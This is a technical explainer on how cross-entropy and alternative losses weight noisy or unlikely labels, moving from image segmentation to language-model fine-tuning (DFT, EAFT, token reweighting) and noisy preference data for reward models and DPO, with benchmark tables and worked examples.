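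Saif and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences within three points as equivalent, and by that standard GCE's drop was equivalent to cross-entropy's on both datasets. The small improvement on burn scars came almost entirely from one network, whose accuracy with clean labels also fell by five points. On the aerial photographs, GCE was about three points worse than cross-entropy with noisy labels, because it was already worse with clean ones. They used GCE's published settings without tuning, so a better *q* might have helped.

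The kind of label error mattered more than the choice of loss. Saif and colleagues compared the four kinds on nine datasets. Shifted labels did the least harm on all nine, and coarse labels or missing objects did the most on seven. This may be partly because the shifts went in a random direction for each image, so their effects could partly cancel, whereas a missing object is always labelled as background. But shifts were still the least harmful when they all went the same way, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation.

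Real map errors reduced model accuracy more than the closest simulated errors did on four of five datasets. On one of these, covering the Chesapeake Bay area, accuracy fell by 21.4 points with real errors and 12.1 points with simulated ones. But the real labels there were also less accurate than the simulated ones, and at equal label quality the difference was only 0.2 points.

Correcting some of the labels could help much more than GCE did. On the burn scars, training on a random quarter of the images, with clean labels, gave an mIoU 14 points higher than training on all the images with coarse labels. On the aerial photographs, where the errors did less harm, Saif and colleagues could not tell which was better.

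## The same weighting in language models

A language model is also a classifier. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so there are far more classes than in ImageNet.

Developers pretrain a model on a large amount of text and then usually adapt it by supervised fine-tuning. People or a stronger model write responses to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce those responses. The loss is cross-entropy at every token of the response, with the demonstrated token as the label. A 500-token solution to a maths problem therefore acts as 500 labelled examples. Each has a weight of 2(1 − p_y), so the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability get the most weight.

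### Why a demonstrated token can be unlikely

A badly fitted photograph is either mislabelled or hard. A word in a text can also fit badly because there are other ways to say the same thing. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a demonstration that reads "The answer is, umm essentially" followed by a number. If the number is 6 and the right answer is 5, that token is wrong. "Essentially" is also unlikely, but only because "basically" or "roughly" would have done just as well. A token can also be unlikely because it contains information that is new to the model, such as the name of a drug it has rarely seen.

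Suppose the right probabilities at some position are 0.4 for "basically", 0.3 for "essentially" and 0.3 for "roughly". A model that matches them exactly still gives a demonstrated "essentially" a weight of 1.4. Over many demonstrations, the pulls towards the three words would cancel. But a fine-tuning set often has only one response per prompt, and *InfoSFT* (2026) warns that pushing each observed response towards probability 1 can overfit its particular wording.

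*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests whether a token is replaceable by swapping it for another in a correct solution and checking whether the answer stays correct. Changing "calculate" to "determine" kept the answer correct, while changing "consider" to "break" led to a wrong answer. Many unlikely tokens in maths solutions seem to be replaceable. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) ranked frequent tokens by average probability, and the lowest were mostly generic words such as "particular" and "location". The highest were operators, brackets and variable names, where a single error can ruin a solution.

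### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed giving unlikely tokens less weight, and argued for it by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own response *y*, receives a reward *r*, and follows the average of r∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability it gave to that response. The fine-tuning gradient for a demonstrated response y* can take the same form:

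∇log π(y*) = E_{y∼π} [ (1/π(y)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y) ]

On this reading, the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else, and each rewarded response is also weighted by 1/π(y). Wu and colleagues blame this weight for excessively large gradients and poor generalisation.

The factor 1/π(y*) is as misleading here as 1/p_y was for image classifiers, because the model would write y* only with probability π(y*), which cancels the factor. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise notes that the gradient at the logits stays bounded.

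The correction still makes a real difference. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which it treats as a constant when differentiating. The gradient becomes

−p_y ∇log p_y = −∇p_y

This is the gradient of 1 − p_y, which is half of MAE, so the least likely tokens lose nearly all their weight. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the change as a different target probability for each token. The target is always 1 under cross-entropy, but under DFT it is 2p_y − p_y², where p_y is the token's current probability. A token with probability 0.5 has a target of 0.75, while one with probability 0.02 has a target of only 0.04.

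Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. The table shows their average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
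| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

MAE could barely learn a hundred classes of photographs, but those networks started from random parameters. A pretrained model already gives most demonstrated tokens a high probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, measured these starting probabilities in three subjects and compared cross-entropy with the loss −p_y, which they call essentially equivalent to DFT.

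In maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of 0.81 before fine-tuning, and it scored 36.5% after training with −p_y, against 22.7% with cross-entropy. In medicine, the average probability was about 0.5, and the two losses did about equally well. The third subject was a kind of puzzle based on figfont (lettering drawn with keyboard characters) that was apparently absent from the models' pretraining data. The average probability was about 0.01, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of the puzzles after training with cross-entropy but none after training with −p_y. When p_y is 0.01, −p_y gives a token a hundredth of the weight that cross-entropy does, so training starts slowly, as it does with MAE.

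Li, Qiu and colleagues also kept cross-entropy but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. On maths this did about as well as −p_y, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, most of the damage from cross-entropy came from the least likely tenth of tokens. This is good evidence that unlikely tokens were doing the harm, but those tokens could have been errors, odd wordings or steps the model couldn't follow. Li, Qiu and colleagues call them noise but didn't check them individually.

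### What DFT does to variety

Since MAE rewards certainty about the most common label, DFT should make a model settle on one wording or line of reasoning where several are valid. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found signs of this. They sampled 16 answers to each maths problem and recorded the average accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 correct |
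|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| DFT-style weights from the original model | 39.7% | 68.6% |

DFT made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but the model solved slightly fewer problems overall than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the gain in average accuracy may come from the answers being less random. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model with sharper probabilities picks unlikely tokens less often. Testing the cross-entropy model at a lower temperature would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

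The last row of the table uses the same weighting rule as DFT, but takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning. DFT recomputes them as the model changes, which creates a feedback loop. Tokens that start out likely get more weight and become nearly certain, while unlikely tokens lose the little weight they had. Using the frozen copy breaks this loop because each token's weight stays fixed during training. Ou and Zhang saw the same feedback under robust losses on images.

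The loss of variety also matters for later training. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to models that had first been trained with either ordinary fine-tuning or DFT. Qwen3-8B-Base then reached 42.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 39.6% with DFT, although the DFT version had been 13 points ahead before reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the DFT version was still three points ahead afterwards.

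The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using DFT's weights at a much larger scale, to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters. The developers also penalised drift from the original model, because DFT alone is known to cause it.

### Confident conflicts

Fine-tuning on one subject often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced it to a particular kind of unlikely token. They measured both the probability of each demonstrated token and the entropy of the model's prediction. Demonstrations contained a cluster of tokens for which both were low, while text the model had written itself did not. At these tokens, which they call confident conflicts, the model strongly predicts one continuation and the demonstration has another.

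Their example is a demonstration that uses "truncated icosahedron" where the model would predict "ball". The label is correct, and even more precise, so a confident conflict is not necessarily a wrong label. In a first experiment, they ignored every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, and the forgetting nearly disappeared.

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) does this gradually. It multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's predicted distribution over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by log 20 so that the factor lies between 0 and 1. The next table applies the rule to two tokens, each with a p_y of 0.02.

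| Where the other 0.98 goes | Cross-entropy weight | DFT weight | EAFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on one other token | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| evenly over 19 other tokens | 1.96 | 0.04 | 1.95 |

DFT can't tell the two apart, and EAFT suppresses only the conflict.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicts producing much larger gradients than uncertain predictions do. At equal p_y, however, the gradients are not much larger. The example weight is the same in both rows, and the Euclidean norm of the gradient is only about 1.4 times as large in the first. The gradients differ far more in direction. In the first row, the whole downward push of 0.98 falls on the one token the model predicted confidently, while in the second no token is pushed down by more than about 0.05. Overwriting a single confident prediction seems a more likely cause of forgetting than the size of the step.

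*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) recommends nearly the reverse, masking high-entropy tokens because they dominate the gradient. These tokens do contribute more to the gradient than well-fitted tokens, but confident conflicts have weights just as large.

To test EAFT, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 19,000 maths solutions from a much larger model, keeping only those with correct answers. They then tested the models on maths and on three benchmarks of general ability, which covered knowledge, instruction-following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

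| Model | Test | Before | Cross-entropy | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | maths | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| | general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | maths | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | maths | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |

All three models learned almost as much maths with EAFT as with cross-entropy, and forgot less. With DFT, all three learned less maths than with cross-entropy, and two forgot more. Since the solutions had correct answers, most of the forgetting must come from correct but unfamiliar tokens rather than errors.

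EAFT is not designed to catch wrong tokens in general. It gives a high weight to filler such as "umm", because filler tends to appear where the model is unsure of what comes next. When Yu and colleagues inserted noise tokens into demonstrations and weighted all tokens by entropy alone, 55% of the noise tokens ranked in the top tenth by weight, compared with the 10% expected from random weights.

### Token-weighting methods compared

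DFT did much better than cross-entropy in one set of maths experiments and worse in the other. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, September 2026) makes the reason clearer. They trained three models on NuminaMath-CoT for maths and on a separate dataset for programming, using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Besides DFT and EAFT, they tested ProFit, which ignores tokens below a probability threshold, and TALR, a softer version of DFT with a minimum weight. The table gives average accuracy.

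| Method | Maths: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Code: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 39.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 15.5% | 21.9% | 20.0% | 30.2% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| EAFT | 14.4% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 31.1% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| ProFit | 26.9% | 34.4% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 42.2% | 44.2% |
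| TALR | 28.2% | 35.8% | 33.9% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 40.7% |
| DFT | 32.8% | 37.5% | 34.7% | 32.8% | 42.2% | 40.0% |

In maths, every method that gives unlikely tokens less weight beat cross-entropy by at least 11 points. EAFT, which keeps the weight of unlikely tokens where the model is unsure, made almost no difference. In programming, the advantage mostly disappeared, and on Qwen3-4B-Base DFT lost nearly all of cross-entropy's gain. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues also found DFT slightly worse than cross-entropy on code. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DFT scored 42.2% and cross-entropy scored 43.9%.

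The quality of the demonstrations probably explains much of this. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on NuminaMath-CoT with cross-entropy made it worse at maths, so it had little to learn from those solutions and lost nothing by ignoring the unlikely tokens. Diao and colleagues' solutions came from a much stronger model, and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them with cross-entropy raised its score by 23 points. DFT achieved only half that gain, presumably because many of the unlikely tokens contained the new information.

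Li, He and colleagues also tested their own method, SCALE, which averaged 37.8%, 43.6% and 36.6% on maths. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, then learns how strongly to apply the resulting changes, sometimes reversing them. These figures overstate its performance, because for each benchmark they chose the best of 42 settings by its score on that same benchmark.

The comparison provides little evidence about forgetting. All the methods raised the average score on three general benchmarks above its level before fine-tuning, probably because most of the models were base models with no earlier training in answering questions.

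### Do easy tokens use up the training signal?

*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. It argues that frequent, easy tokens dominate the gradient, so the rare tokens on which correct reasoning depends contribute too little to it. The paper expresses this as an inequality in which the expected gradient of an easy token is much larger than that of a hard one.

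Cross-entropy gives a token more weight when the model assigns it a lower probability, p_y. A token with a p_y of 0.99 has a weight of 0.02, and one with a p_y of 0.3 has a weight of 1.4. *ConfPO* (2025) reports measurements of the same pattern in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, where a token's gradient shrinks as the model's confidence in it grows.

The argument could still hold for the total weight, since easy tokens are far more numerous. Suppose a response has 900 easy tokens and 100 hard ones, and the hard ones have a p_y of 0.3 and a combined weight of 140. If the easy tokens have a p_y of 0.99, they add 18, or 11% of the total. If they have a p_y of only 0.9, they add 180, or 56%. So easy tokens can make up most of the weight, but only while the model hasn't learned them well.

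Early in pretraining, nearly every token has close to the maximum weight, so a token's total weight depends mainly on how often it occurs. Each token is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that in pretraining, the embedding of a token that occurs only once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the squared gradient that a common token's embedding does. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from a model that has already learned the common patterns.

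Weights are only a rough guide to a training step's effect, because gradients can cancel. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, tested this effect while training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. When they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same way as in a full update. Using only tokens above 0.75 gave a very different result. The probabilities of likely tokens even changed more when the update excluded those tokens than when it used only them.

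This was reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text itself and so produces relatively few unlikely tokens. Demonstrations written by someone else contain more, so unlikely tokens should dominate fine-tuning at least as strongly, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

Removing easy tokens can still help. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) treats uninformative tokens as label noise, where the wrong "label" is the decision to train on them. It scores each token by how much its loss falls from a base model to a better one, and trains only on the highest-scoring share. This improved results on several tasks. But the rule drops both tokens that the two models predict well and tokens that neither can predict. The second group has large weights and may well be noise. Dropping the first group mainly changes the average, because the loss is divided by the number of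 tokens kept. If only 100 tokens in 1,000 remain, each one contributes ten times as much to the average. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that easy tokens had made up much of the gradient.

### Wrong labels in preference data

Many developers also train language models on preferences. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to give each response a score, so that the preferred one scores higher. The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the margin *m*, the preferred response's score minus the other's, into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

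L = −log σ(m)

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this is logistic regression on differences in reward. The slope of the loss gives each pair a weight of 1 − σ(m), where m is the reward of the response labelled better minus the reward of the other, so the pairs that the model orders against their labels get the most weight. If the model's rewards for two responses differ by 3, the pair has a weight of 0.05 when the label agrees with the model and 0.95 when it disagrees.

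Wrong labels are harder to define in preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that some favour confident answers even when they are wrong. In theory, disagreement does limited harm, because randomly flipping fewer than half the labels shrinks the margins but doesn't change which response in each pair ranks higher. Even a habit of picking the first response is equivalent to symmetric noise, because the order in which the two responses appear is arbitrary. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this equivalence and shows that symmetric losses are robust to such noise in reward models.

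Experiments also suggest that reward models tolerate a fair amount of label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted the training labels and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs. Accuracy was 84.3% without added noise and between 80.8% and 84.6% with systematically shifted labels. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, with entirely random labels. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74% in every condition except the random one, perhaps because the better response is more obvious there.

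In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the predicted scaling trend still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. But the noise was generated by the Bradley–Terry model, so the flipped labels were mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. Errors on clear-cut pairs would have larger weights and could do more damage.

One correction is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a known flip rate ε, where L(m) is the loss for the label as given and L(−m) the loss for the opposite label:

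L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Differentiating it shows that the weight of every pair rises by the same constant:

weight = 1 − σ(m) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 10%, the constant is 0.125. Suppose ten similar pairs have a margin of 3 in favour of the better response, and one label is wrong. Under the ordinary loss, the nine right labels pull with a total of 0.43 and the wrong one pulls back with 0.95, so training shrinks the margin. With the correction, these totals rise to 1.55 and 1.08. The difference, 0.47, equals the total pull of ten right labels under the ordinary loss.

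The correction works by keeping weight on well-fitted pairs, as the unhinged loss does, and it gives the wrong label slightly more weight than before. It relies on similar pairs to outweigh that label, so it can't stop a large model from memorising a wrong label on a pair unlike any other. It also needs an estimate of ε, which the guide puts at 5–20% for most real annotation, and it assumes that labels are flipped at random. If annotators consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer is the majority label, and a model trained with the correction will learn to prefer it too.
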